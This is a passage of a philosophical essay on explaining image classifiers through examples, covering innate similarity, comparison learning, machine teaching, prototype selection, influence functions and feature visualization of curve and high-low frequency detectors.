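If the weights can't come from logic, they may come from biology. In the essay *Natural Kinds* (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine agreed that nobody had defined similarity in logical terms, but thought that all learning depends on it. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle, so it must have some standard by which the ellipse is closer to the circle. It can't have learned every such standard, because learning anything from a reward already requires one. Without a standard to start from, Quine argued, all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different, which is roughly the conclusion of the ugly duckling theorem.

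On this view, a child who learns "yellow" from things that adults point to does not have to rule out grue-like possibilities, because they never occur to the child. A few corrections will teach the child what it mainly has to learn, which is how far yellow extends towards orange and green. Teacher and child also start with much the same standards, so the reading that seems obvious to the teacher will probably seem obvious to the child. For ordinary words, this is a good answer to Augustine's and Wittgenstein's doubts. Their alternative readings are all possible, but human learners by nature seldom take most of them seriously.

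Quine explained the fit between inborn standards and the world by natural selection. Creatures whose expectations were wrong tended to die before they could reproduce. But this explains only why the standards work for things that affected survival. Quine's own example of the limits is color, which stands out to people and helps them find food but matters little in physics.

Natural selection has not fitted innate human standards to image classifiers. There is still some reason to expect the two to agree, since people label the training photographs, and a model that reproduces their labels must respond to something that correlates with the differences they see. In the horse photographs, however, the tag also correlated with the horses. Innate standards make the horse stand out to people more than the tag, whichever of the two the classifier used.

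People can revise their standards. Quine points out that science has taught them to group things in ways that would not have seemed natural to them, such as putting whales with mammals rather than fish. This leaves open how a person could use examples to begin such a revision without already knowing where it should lead.

### Two cases side by side

The psychologist Dedre Gentner has spent decades studying one way this happens. According to her theory, people who compare two things try to line up their parts and the relations among them, which makes them notice a common structure they had missed in each thing on its own. They can do this without knowing the structure beforehand, as long as they have some reason to compare the two things and see enough obvious likeness to get started.

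Gentner and Namy (1999), in *Comparison in the Development of Categories*, tested this with four-year-olds. A child saw a picture of something, such as a bicycle, learned a made-up word for it, and then picked another thing with the same name. The choice might be between a pair of glasses, which looks rather like a bicycle, and a skateboard, which is also for riding. Children who had seen one picture tended to choose the look-alike. Children who had seen a bicycle and a tricycle together, under the same name, were more likely to choose the skateboard. This is surprising because the glasses look like the tricycle too, so if the children had merely added up visible similarities, the second picture should have made them choose the glasses more often.

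In *Analogical Encoding Facilitates Knowledge Transfer in Negotiation*, Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999) gave business students two written cases that illustrated the same bargaining strategy. Some students considered the cases one at a time, and others compared them. All of them then negotiated face to face in a situation where the strategy would be useful. Those who had compared the cases were nearly three times as likely to use it. Both groups had read the same cases, so the difference came from the comparison and not from extra information. Nobody had to tell the students in advance which features of the cases mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the reading version's claim that only a person who already knows the relevant features can pick them out.

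Comparison can show a feature that we have no words for. Elgin mentions a physical therapist who demonstrates a movement too fine-grained to describe. The patient learns it by seeing the right movement and then a similar but wrong one.

How much comparing examples helps with a classifier depends on which examples people compare. Two horse photographs with tags share both the tag and the horse, and the horse is easier to match across the two. It would be more useful to compare the car with the tag, which the classifier calls a horse, to the same car without it. Teachers use pairs that differ in a single respect for this reason. But a person or procedure first has to find the right pair.

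A reader may also wrongly assume that a set of examples must have something in common. Goodman describes three discs: one half red and half blue, one half blue and half yellow, and one half yellow and half red. Any two share a color, but no color is common to all three. The horse classifier could produce a similar set, with a tag and a rider in one photograph, a rider and a hurdle in the next, and a hurdle and a tag in a third. A reader who looked for one feature behind all three labels would find only the horse, if each picture had one, and would be wrong about why the classifier chose those labels.

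### A beak has to point somewhere

Even a reader who has found the right feature has to separate it from the form in which it appears. Mann considers this as another objection to her proposal, based on Buckner's account of deep convolutional neural networks, which have long been used for images. In Buckner's account, the network converts a picture step by step into forms that are less and less affected by "nuisance variation", meaning differences such as size, position and angle that don't change what the thing is. If the network's representation of a robin leaves out pose altogether, it seems no picture could show what the network has learned, because a robin in a picture always has some pose.

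Mann answers that this confuses how the network works with the tools people use to understand it. A picture of the representation itself would indeed be inaccurate. But a drawing of a beak that points left can exemplify having a beak, as long as the reader ignores the direction. Ornithologists likewise teach students about robins in general by showing them particular robins. Mann seems right that a picture can exemplify an abstract feature, but it can only do so alongside irrelevant detail.

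In the reading version, though, readers disregard the direction of the beak because they know that birds turn their heads, and the model may not disregard it. If nearly all the robins in the training photographs faced left, the direction might affect the label, and a reader who ignored it would miss a relevant feature. Either someone who knows the model has to say what to disregard, or the examples have to show it.

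A set of examples can show which features matter if the examples vary. Buckner describes a method from geometry in which one enlarges, rotates or reflects a figure and sees which of its properties stay the same through every change. A set of pictures could do something similar for a label. If a classifier labels a bird "robin" whether its beak points left, right or up, and whether it is near or far, readers can see that direction and distance make little difference, even if they didn't know it before. But the method only covers variations that somebody has thought to include. If every picture has a lawn in it, readers can't tell whether the lawn affects the label.

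### What a reader still has to know

The person who learns "sepia" from a brown patch is a counterexample to the reading version. They have to know that the word names a color and be able to tell this brown from others, but they don't have to know beforehand which color is sepia. The children with the bicycle and the business students also needed only this kind of preparation.

A reader therefore needs a set of candidate features that includes the relevant one, and some way to rule out the others. For a picture labeled "robin", the candidates might be the breast, the background, the lighting and the small print. Requiring this isn't circular, because a reader who has the candidates is still far from understanding the classification and doesn't yet know which of them the label depends on. The reader doesn't need names for the features and may not notice one until they compare examples, but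 they must be able to see it. They also need to know enough about the explanation method to realize that they are looking for what the model responds to, not what robins look like.

This requirement is weaker than the one in the objection, but it may still not be met, and the reader may not notice. The count of predicates shows that people can't consider every possible feature, so they always work from a selection. Elgin says that what an example conveys about other cases depends on background assumptions that may be mistaken. If the selection leaves out the tag, it will still include a feature that fits every horse photograph, the horse itself, so the reader will have no obvious reason to keep looking. It would have been more useful to know that a fifth of the photographs had writing in the corner than to know more about horses, which would only add parts of horses to the list.

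## A teacher can have the understanding that the learner lacks

An engineer who already knows about the copyright tag can explain the horse classifier to someone who doesn't by showing them the same car with and without the tag. The engineer had to understand the classifier to choose this pair, but the learner can learn from it without already understanding the classifier.

Half of Mann's answer to the objection is that a teacher can have the understanding that the learner lacks. She distinguishes examples that give people a new understanding from examples that pass on what somebody has already understood, and she has the second kind in mind for lay users. Once experts understand a classifier, they can design exemplars for people with little background knowledge and tailor them to each group's needs.

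Elgin similarly distinguishes examples used for teaching from a mine inspector's air sample, which can reveal something nobody knew. People who teach with examples typically decide what an example should exemplify before they try to convey it, and she calls such examples "vehicles of information transfer, not sources of knowledge or understanding". The transfer can still fail, as it may when the naturalist's companions are unsure how far another plant can differ from the goldenrod.

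### The fewest examples that will do

Computer scientists have studied how much a knowledgeable teacher can achieve with examples alone. Their field, machine teaching, looks for the smallest set of chosen examples that lets a learner identify the right concept, as *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (2026) describes it. An early and influential measure comes from Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*. Their learner starts with a list of possible rules, each of which sorts every case into "yes" or "no". The teacher knows which rule is right and shows labeled cases until it is the only one on the list that fits them all. The teaching dimension is the number of examples this takes for the rule that is hardest to teach, if the teacher chooses as well as possible:

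td(C) = max<sub>c ∈ C</sub> min<sub>τ ∈ T(c)</sub> |τ|

Here C is the list of rules, T(c) contains every sequence of labeled examples that fits rule c and no other rule on the list, and |τ| is the length of the sequence τ.

The definition has to stop the teacher and learner from agreeing on a code in advance. If they agreed that picture number seven means "rule seven", the learner could get the rule from that one picture without learning anything from its label. Goldman and Kearns prevent this by requiring the examples to work for every learner who chooses only rules that fit the labels. Later researchers have looked for definitions that need fewer examples and still forbid such codes. Of these, "non-clashing" teaching needs the fewest examples, according to *The Computational Complexity of Positive Non-Clashing Teaching in Graphs* (2025).

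The teaching dimension depends heavily on which other rules are on the list. Suppose a learner thinks that a classifier either labels all of 10,000 pictures correctly or gets exactly one of them wrong. If it gets one wrong, the teacher only needs to show that picture. But if it makes no mistakes, the teacher has to show all 10,000, because any picture left out could be the one it gets wrong. Goldman and Kearns use a list with this structure as a worst case, since no list of 10,001 rules can require more than 10,000 examples. They also show that removing a single rule can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If the learner's list left out the possibility that the classifier makes no mistakes, one example would always be enough.

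A teacher who knows the right rule must also work out which examples to use. Goldman and Kearns prove that finding the shortest sequence of examples is in general as hard as minimum set cover, a well-known problem for which nobody expects a fast exact method. A simple shortcut is to keep choosing the example that eliminates the most remaining rules, which produces a sequence reasonably close to the shortest.

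### What a learner gains by expecting help

The learner in this theory only checks rules against labels and ignores that somebody chose the examples. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) argues that people can do better. (This is the psychologist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher.) In the paper's rectangle game, a teacher thinks of a rectangle on a board and marks points as inside or outside it. To be certain of the rectangle from the points alone, a learner needs six points, two in opposite corners and one just outside each of the four sides. A learner who assumes that the teacher is trying to help can make a strong guess from two. If both are inside, they are probably opposite corners, because a helpful teacher would have little reason to mark two points in the middle.

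Shafto and colleagues describe this reasoning, which they call pedagogical sampling, with two equations. In both, *h* is a hypothesis about the right answer and *d* is the set of examples, or data:

P<sub>teacher</sub>(*d* | *h*) ∝ P<sub>learner</sub>(*h* | *d*)<sup>α</sup>

P<sub>learner</sub>(*h* | *d*) = P<sub>teacher</sub>(*d* | *h*) P(*h*) / Σ<sub>*h*′</sub> P<sub>teacher</sub>(*d* | *h*′) P(*h*′)

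The first equation describes the teacher, who tends to choose examples that would make the learner believe the right hypothesis. The number α sets how strong this tendency is. When α is zero, the teacher picks at random among the examples that fit the hypothesis, and as α grows, the teacher picks the best ones more often. The second equation applies Bayes' theorem to the learner, who considers how plausible each hypothesis was to begin with, P(*h*), and how likely a helpful teacher would be to choose these examples if that hypothesis were true.

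Each equation depends on the other, because the teacher has to predict what the learner will conclude and the learner has to predict what the teacher will choose. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks at random, work out what a learner would conclude, then what a teacher would choose for that learner, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people go through all these steps in their heads.

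Their simplest illustration is a line of three cells. The right answer is an unbroken stretch of one, two or three cells, which gives six possibilities, and the teacher labels two of the cells as inside or outside. Suppose the answer is the whole line. A teacher who picked at random would choose each pair of cells a third of the time. Labeling two neighboring cells would leave the learner with a probability of 0.5 for the whole line and 0.5 for a shorter stretch, while labeling the two end cells would leave only the whole line. With α set to 1, a helpful teacher therefore chooses the ends with probability 1 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or one half.

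The learner can use this too, by considering what the teacher could have shown but didn't. Suppose the teacher shows that the left cell is inside and the right cell is outside. The answer could be the left cell alone or the left two cells, and if the teacher had picked the pair at random, these would be equally likely. But a teacher who meant the left cell alone could have chosen either of two pairs that would have left no doubt, and would choose this one only a fifth of the time. A teacher who meant the left two cells had no clearer pair to show, and would choose this one a third of the time. The probability that the answer is the left two cells is therefore (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5), or about 0.63, and it keeps rising if the teacher and learner continue to reason about each other.

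People playing the rectangle game behaved much as the equations predict. When they taught with points inside the rectangle, 87% of those points were in the corners, after a correction for area. Learners who saw two inside points and believed that a teacher had chosen them tended to draw rectangles with the points in the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not.

Assuming that someone chose the examples to be helpful can also mislead people. In another experiment, participants saw three examples of a "widget", a box with a line in it, and judged whether boxes with lines of other lengths were also widgets. Some saw examples that a teacher had chosen to show the range of lengths, and others saw random ones. Within each group, the researchers told some participants that a teacher had chosen the examples and others that the examples were random. Those who saw random examples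 but believed that a teacher had chosen them accepted the narrowest range of lengths. Someone looking at nine prototypes of "robin" may make a similar mistake if they assume that somebody picked the photographs to show what the classifier responds to.

Even a teacher who wants to help must predict how the learner will read the example. Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, asked people to teach three short bead patterns with a single necklace of ten beads in two colors. If the patterns are 000, 11 and 001, the necklace 0000000111 also fits 13 wrong sets of patterns, while 0001100011 fits 46. Human teachers tended to make simple necklaces like the first, as pedagogical sampling predicts. But learners did better with the necklaces people made than with those selected using its equations. Ham and colleagues suggest that human teachers expect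 learners to read a necklace from left to right, which the standard equations don't account for.

### One watermark among sixteen features

An invented example shows how much a teacher's knowledge helps a learner. Suppose that pictures differ in 16 yes/no features, such as a red breast, a lawn, a feeder and a watermark, and that a classifier labels a picture "robin" exactly when it has the watermark. The learner knows that the classifier uses only one feature, but not which one, or whether its presence or its absence leads to the label. The learner therefore starts with 16 × 2 = 32 possible rules, 31 of which are wrong.

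A teacher who knows the rule needs two examples. The first is any picture with the watermark, which the classifier labels "robin". If this picture has a lawn, it rules out "robin if there is no lawn" but not "robin if there is a lawn". It likewise leaves one rule for every other feature, so 16 rules remain. The second picture is identical except that it has no watermark, and the classifier no longer labels it "robin". The 15 remaining rules about other features each predict the same label for both pictures, so they are wrong, and only the watermark rule is left. Any single picture leaves 16 rules, so the teaching dimension of this list is two.

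Someone without a teacher can make up pictures and have the classifier label them. The first label again leaves 16 rules. The person then changes eight of the features at once. If the label changes, the relevant feature is one of those eight, and otherwise it is one of the other eight. Repeating this leaves four rules, then two, then one, which makes five queries. No method can guarantee finding the rule with fewer, because a yes/no answer can at best halve the list, and log<sub>2</sub> 32 = 5.

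A person who sees only random labeled pictures needs more of them. Suppose each feature is present in half of all pictures, independently of the others. The first picture rules out "robin if there is no watermark", which leaves the 30 rules about other features. Each of these agrees with the classifier on a random picture half the time, so the expected number that match every label after *m* pictures is 30 / 2<sup>*m*</sup>. This is 30 / 256 = 0.117 after eight pictures and 30 / 512 = 0.059 after nine, so it takes nine to get below 0.1.

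| Examples seen | Wrong rules left with a teacher | Wrong rules left with queries | Expected wrong rules left with random pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 31 | 31 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 3 | – | 3 | 3.75 |
| 4 | – | 1 | 1.88 |
| 5 | – | 0 | 0.94 |
| 8 | – | – | 0.12 |
| 9 | – | – | 0.06 |

The figures for random pictures are optimistic, because features in real photographs tend to occur together. If the lawn and the watermark were both present or both absent in 95% of the photographs, the lawn rule would still fit all nine random examples with probability 0.95<sup>9</sup>, or 63%. The teacher's pair would work as well as before, because the teacher chose it to separate the watermark from everything else.

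A teacher can also handle a much longer list of possible rules. Suppose the learner thinks the classifier may combine features, such as requiring a watermark and a lawn but no feeder. Each of the 16 features could then be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives 3<sup>16</sup> possible rules, or about 43 million. The original pair is no longer enough, because the rule "watermark and lawn" still fits if both pictures have a lawn. But the teacher needs only one more picture, which keeps the watermark and reverses the other 15 features. The classifier still labels it "robin", so none of those features can be part of the rule. The total of three pictures agrees with a general result by Goldman and Kearns, who prove that for rules of this kind a teacher needs two more examples than there are relevant features, unless every feature is relevant.

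### When the watermark is not on the list

Now suppose the learner ignores watermarks and considers only the other 15 features. All 30 rules on their list are wrong.

The teacher's two pictures look the same to this learner but have different labels, so the second eliminates all 15 rules that the first left.

The person who queries the classifier may be worse off. Each query eliminates about half of the remaining rules, whatever the classifier answers, so the process always ends with exactly one rule, and that rule is wrong. The person could discover this by testing the last rule again, but the procedure does not include this step.

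Nine random pictures would usually refute all 30 rules, leaving the learner with no explanation. But if lawns and watermarks occurred together as often as before, the lawn rule would again have a 63% chance of surviving, and the learner would probably believe it.

The teacher's failure is the most useful of these, because two seemingly identical pictures with different labels are strong evidence that something is missing from the learner's list of hypotheses. A person can look again and may notice the watermark, but the learners in these theories can't, because their lists are fixed. Ham and colleagues explicitly assume that teacher and learner both know all the hypotheses. Shafto and colleagues leave the case of learners who encounter new concepts to future work.

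A teacher who knows that the learner is overlooking a watermark in the corner of the picture can draw an arrow to it or just mention it. The pair of examples is still useful, because it lets learners check what the teacher says instead of taking it on trust. Teachers can also tell learners which features to ignore. *XAI with Machine Teaching When Humans Are (Not) Informed About the Irrelevant Features* (Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues, 2023) compares people who have this information with people who don't.

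The reply therefore answers the reading version of the objection only if the teacher understands both the classifier and the learner. An engineer who has spent months thinking about watermarks may forget that other people don't see them.

### Where the teacher's understanding came from

Some philosophers doubt that one person can give another understanding. *Social Epistemology and the Acquisition of Understanding* argues that a speaker can give a hearer knowledge, but not an understanding of a whole subject. A common reason is that people have to grasp for themselves how things are connected. This seems right, but it is hardly a reason to give up teaching by example. A learner who compares the two car pictures and then predicts what the classifier will do with a tagged bicycle grasps the connection for themselves.

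The person who shows the example may not need to understand it either. Malfatti (2019), in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, argues that people can gain understanding from speakers who lack it, if a theory or some other representation carries the relevant information. For instance, a support worker might help a customer understand by forwarding the engineer's two pictures without knowing why they matter. But the pictures came from an engineer who understood the classifier.

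In both formal theories, Goldman and Kearns's and that of Shafto and colleagues, the teacher already knows the right rule. That is reasonable for a school, where the lesson is usually something that people worked out long ago. With a new classifier, there may be nobody who knows the rule and could teach it.

One proposal is to use a program as the teacher. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) describes explanation by examples as a form of teaching, in which the explainer chooses examples using a model of what the user already believes. In *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the explainer is the XAI system, and the user is a passive recipient. Such a program can look up what the classifier does with any picture, but that doesn't mean it understands why. It may still choose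 good examples, because a procedure can sometimes do so without that understanding.

How much people lose by having no teacher varies widely. Goldman and Kearns prove that the number of queries needed to identify any rule on a list is never smaller than the teaching dimension, but it can be only a little larger. If the classifier used one feature out of a million, a teacher would still need two examples, and a person without a teacher would need 21 queries, if the feature was on their list and they could alter pictures freely. But if a classifier mislabels exactly one of 10,000 pictures, a teacher who knows which one can show it immediately, while someone who has to search might check 9,999 to be sure which it is.

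The reply thus explains how one person can pass an understanding of a classifier on to many others, but not how the first person got it, since that person can't have learned it from a teacher. The researchers who discovered the copyright tag, for instance, had to start from saliency maps.

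## A procedure can find examples that nobody yet understands

Elgin contrasts examples used for teaching with an air sample that a mining inspector sends to a laboratory to find out what gases are in a shaft. The inspector can't choose the air for what it exemplifies, because nobody knows that yet. The inspector decides only where, when and how to take the sample.

That does require some knowledge. Methane, for instance, is lighter than air and tends to gather under the roof, so a sample taken at floor level could miss it. But an inspector can learn this from a textbook without learning how much methane is in this particular shaft. The inspector has to understand the sampling procedure beforehand, but not the result, and is therefore a counterexample to the selection version, as the tailor's apprentice was.

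Even a good sample doesn't settle what it is a sample of. Elgin asks whether air sampled from a mine is typical of the whole mine or only of a certain depth. Pollsters have the same difficulty. The claim that a poll represents all likely voters is informative but may be wrong, while the claim that it represents everyone who shares the opinions in it is true but useless.

Mann applies this idea to experts who study neural networks. Her main example is the Circuits project, in which researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere examined about 10,000 neurons of an image classifier. A neuron here is a unit of the network that responds to a region of an image with a single number, its activation. The researchers computed a feature visualization for each neuron without knowing what it would show, much as the inspector fills a container. Mann's reply depends on having a suitable procedure, so it matters what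 goes into such procedures.

### Typical images and odd ones out

In a talk, Kim and colleagues gave the example of someone who receives a billion images and wants to know what they are like. A few typical images would help, but they would leave out the unusual ones. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) proposes a method for this situation, MMD-critic, which selects both typical examples, called prototypes, and unusual ones, called criticisms.

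The procedure starts with a kernel, a formula that gives a number for how alike two images are. A common choice is

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖<sup>2</sup>)

Here each image is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of its pixels, and ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two lists. The kernel is 1 for identical images and falls toward 0 as the distance between them grows, and γ sets how quickly it falls.

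The next step is to find a small set S of prototypes that resembles the whole collection X as closely as possible. Szabó (2017), in *Criticism for Interpretability*, writes this as minimizing the square of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). With *n* images and *m* prototypes, this is

MMD<sup>2</sup>(X, S) = (1/*n*<sup>2</sup>) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>) − (2/*nm*) Σ<sub>i,s</sub> k(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>s</sub>) + (1/*m*<sup>2</sup>) Σ<sub>s,t</sub> k(x<sub>s</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>)

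where i and j run over all the images, and s and t over the prototypes. The first term is the same whichever prototypes one picks. The middle term makes the total smaller when the prototypes are similar to many images, and the last makes it larger when they are similar to each other. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so the program adds one prototype at a time, always the one that helps most. For kernels that meet certain conditions, this achieves at least 63% of the greatest possible improvement.

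To find criticisms, the program calculates for each image x how much more similar it is, on average, to the collection than to the prototypes:

f(x) = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>i</sub> k(x, x<sub>i</sub>) − (1/*m*) Σ<sub>s</sub> k(x, x<sub>s</sub>)

Images for which this number is far from zero, in either direction, are candidates. An extra term keeps the criticisms from all being alike.

Suppose there are five photographs of robins, four on lawns and one on snow. The similarity is 0.8 between any two lawn photographs, 0.1 between a lawn photograph and the snow photograph, and 1 between a photograph and itself. If the program may choose one prototype, a lawn photograph gives an MMD<sup>2</sup> of 0.616 − 1.4 + 1 = 0.216, and the snow photograph gives 0.616 − 0.56 + 1 = 1.056. The program picks a lawn photograph because its MMD<sup>2</sup> is lower. For each of the other lawn photographs, f is 0.7 − 0.8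 = −0.1, and for the snow photograph it is 0.28 − 0.1 = 0.18, so the snow photograph becomes the criticism.

The procedure did not require anyone to know beforehand that snow was unusual in this collection. But it also selected the examples without using a classifier, which is a common weakness of prototype methods. Calculating the similarities from a network's internal activations instead of from pixels avoids this, because two photographs then count as alike if the network processes them alike.

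One later version, from *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017), gives each prototype its own weight, so that one can represent many images and another only a few. The original method is still available in software such as DEEL's *MMDCritic*.

### The training images that mattered most

A more direct way to involve the model is to look for the training images that affected a particular decision. One could delete an image, retrain the model and see what changes, but this would take a full training run for every image. Influence functions estimate that change without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted them to neural networks in 2017.

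Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which measures how wrong the model is about image z when its adjustable numbers are θ. Training looks for the numbers θ̂ that make the average loss as small as possible. The influence of a training image z on the loss for a test image z<sub>test</sub> is then

I(z, z<sub>test</sub>) = −∇L(z<sub>test</sub>, θ̂)<sup>T</sup> H<sup>−1</sup> ∇L(z, θ̂)

This formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) describes how the loss for the training image changes as each trained number changes. H is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves around θ̂. Multiplying by −H<sup>−1</sup> gives the direction and rate at which the trained numbers would shift if the training image counted slightly more. The remaining gradient converts this shift into a change in the loss for the test image. A negative result means the training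 image helped. Removing one of *n* images reduces its weight by 1/*n*, so the estimated effect of removing it is −I/*n*.

The simplest case is a model with only one adjustable number, which training sets to the average of ten measurements. Suppose the average is 5 and one measurement is 14. The method estimates that removing this measurement would lower the model's number by (14 − 5)/10 = 0.9, to 4.1. The model's number would actually fall to the average of the other nine, 36/9 = 4, so the estimate is close.

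The method is less reliable for deep networks. Its derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it, which is often not quite true. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, the table H would have a trillion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Still, the method can find examples nobody would have thought to look for. When Koh and Liang examined a network that distinguished dogs from fish, one of the training images that had most helped it recognize a certain fish was a picture of a dog.

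Influence is still used for language models. The 2026 method mentioned at the beginning, for instance, uses it to explain a prediction with a few training texts. Anyone running such a method needs to know the model, its training data and its loss, but not which features of a text mattered.

### An image that starts as noise

Feature visualization computes a new image instead of selecting an existing one. The basic technique, activation maximization, dates from 2009. It looks for the image x* that makes the activation *a* of some unit as large as possible, minus a penalty R for looking unnatural:

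x* = arg max<sub>x</sub> [*a*(x) − λR(x)]

The program starts with random noise. It calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would increase the value in the brackets, changes every pixel slightly in the better direction, and repeats this many times. The penalty R might be the sum of the squared differences between neighboring pixels, which is large for an image that looks like television static. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Without a penalty, the result is often a noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but that a person could not recognize as anything.

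*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) points out that computed images have an advantage over photographs, because every change from the initial noise is there because it increased the activation. This is a little too strong if there is a penalty, since some pixels may have changed only to reduce it. But it is a good reason to think that the main pattern in the image causes the unit to respond, rather than just appearing alongside the cause. Researchers can also compute several images together and reward differences between them. If the unit responds to a second kind of pattern, this makes that pattern more likely to show up.

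The technique doesn't carry over easily to language models, because a program can't change a word by a small amount, as it can a pixel's brightness. In 2025 and 2026, the usual practice was to run a large amount of text through the model, record how strongly a feature was active at each word, and read the passages with the highest activations. The feature is often a combination of neurons, rather than a single one, found by a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a sum of a few components from a very long list.

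People who read only the passages that activate a feature most strongly may misunderstand it, because they don't see what activates it moderately. The Circuits researchers had to deal with the same problem with images.

### Curves, and a feature nobody expected

InceptionV1 is a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories. None of them is "curve", but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in the network whose feature visualizations all show curves, each at a different angle. The images also show contrasting colors on the two sides of each curve and short lines perpendicular to it, so the neurons could plausibly have been responding to one of these instead.

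*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) investigated this mostly with a single neuron. Many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks, so someone who saw only these might have concluded that it detects clocks. The researchers therefore took images from the whole range of activations. Without seeing how strongly the neuron had responded, Cammarata sorted more than 800 of them by hand into four categories: curves in the correct orientation, imperfect curves, curves in a very different orientation, and images without a curve. When the neuron responded strongly, the image reliably had a curve in about the correct orientation.

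Weak responses were harder to explain because many came from images in which Cammarata had seen no suitable curve. When the researchers counted each response in proportion to its strength, curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the total. They attributed much of the rest to faint curves that Cammarata had missed after looking at hundreds of similar images, and a further visualization showed faint curves in many of these images. The researchers are probably right, but treating disagreements as labeling errors makes a hypothesis hard to refute.

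Drawings gave a cleaner test, because the researchers knew exactly what was in them. Simple drawn curves activated the neuron by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image. Angles activated it less, but the response grew as the researchers gradually rounded them into curves. Color and brightness made little difference. When the researchers rotated a photograph of a curve, one neuron's response faded as the next one's grew, and together the neurons in the family covered every orientation.

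Olah and colleagues also describe checks that use no test images. The weights, the numbers that connect neurons, show how the network builds a curve detector from detectors for lines and smaller curves in earlier layers, and that later neurons for circles and spirals use its output. In *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), the researchers set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the detectors work, and its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did. This is strong evidence for that account, since it is hard to build a working copy from a mistaken one.

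High-low frequency detectors are a better test than curve detectors, which people expect a vision system to contain and which biologists had already found in animals. Schubert and colleagues describe fifteen neurons that respond when one side of a region has fine detail and the other side is smooth or blurry. Olah and colleagues report that these neurons confused them at first.

The visualizations showed a fine pattern, in greens and magentas, next to a smooth area. The photographs that activated one of the neurons most strongly included a microphone's mesh and a hummingbird's head feathers, both against a blurry background. The neuron also responded to the border between the brushed metal and the shiny screen of a music player, and to the text of a watermark, which suggests that it detects more than the edges of objects. To test directly whether the neurons respond to a change in detail,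 the researchers generated striped patterns and varied their angle and the difference in fineness between the two sides. Each neuron responded to a limited range of angles.

The weights also supported this interpretation. The strongest inputs to the detectors fell into two groups, one responding to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones. The same two groups fed all the detectors, in different arrangements. The detectors seem mainly to help later neurons find the boundaries of objects, which makes sense because backgrounds in photographs are often out of focus. Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other networks, each time about 30% of the way through the layers.

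The visualizations alone would not have established this. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, cite the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's evaluation that feature visualization isn't enough to infer what a part of a network does. They recommend combining several methods, as biologists do when they study organisms. One of their examples is CLIP, the model that did badly on Waterbirds. If somebody sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A map that highlights the label does not explain why CLIP relies on it. Researchers who looked more closely found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and predict.

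The drawn curves are also closer to Mann's idea of an exemplar than anything the selection procedures produced, because they show little besides a curve. The researchers could draw them only after learning enough from the automatically selected samples to form a guess they could test.

### Explanation methods as a way to explore

The philosophers Zednik and Boelsen (2020) argue in *The Exploratory Role of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that scientists can use explanation methods to explore, as well as to make a finished model transparent. Exploration here includes finding a starting point for research, or a possible explanation to test. It doesn't require anyone to know the answer, and it doesn't have to prove anything.

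They distinguish learning about a model from learning about the world. If a bank uses a model to score credit, and an explanation method shows that a higher income would raise a customer's score, then it would, because the model determines the score. If a similar method shows that losing weight would lower a patient's predicted risk of diabetes, it is only a hypothesis that the actual risk would fall, because the model may be wrong. Mann's kind of understanding is about the classifier, so it needs only inferences about the model.

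Zednik and Boelsen also expect explanation methods to suggest hypotheses about brains. They discuss a study by Cichy and colleagues, who showed 118 images to people and to a neural network. For every pair of images, the researchers measured how much the activity patterns differed, and compared the differences in the network with those in the brain. The order of the network's layers roughly matched the order in which the human brain processes images.

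Olah and colleagues mentioned in 2020 that some neuroscientists thought brains might contain high-low frequency detectors. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, found something similar in mice, using a procedure much like feature visualization. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons, and overnight they trained a network to predict each neuron's responses. They then used the network to compute the image that should excite a neuron most, and 20 more images that were as different from each other as possible but should still produce at least 85% of that response.

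The next day they showed the images to the same mice. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image. This was somewhat less than predicted, but far more than the response to control images that differed from the best image by the same amount. For many neurons, one part of the image had a fixed pattern and the other had different pieces of the same texture, usually with finer detail than the pattern. Like the neurons in InceptionV1, these may help to find the boundaries of objects, though the two kinds are not exactly alike.

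Ding and colleagues contrast their approach with earlier studies, in which researchers mostly chose gratings, faces or other images based on strong assumptions about what neurons respond to. The selection version describes this situation, and the procedure was a way to avoid it.

### What the settings already contain

A defender of the objection can reply that somebody had to choose the kernel, the penalty and the unit, and that the understanding came in through these choices. This is partly right, because the choices do affect the result.

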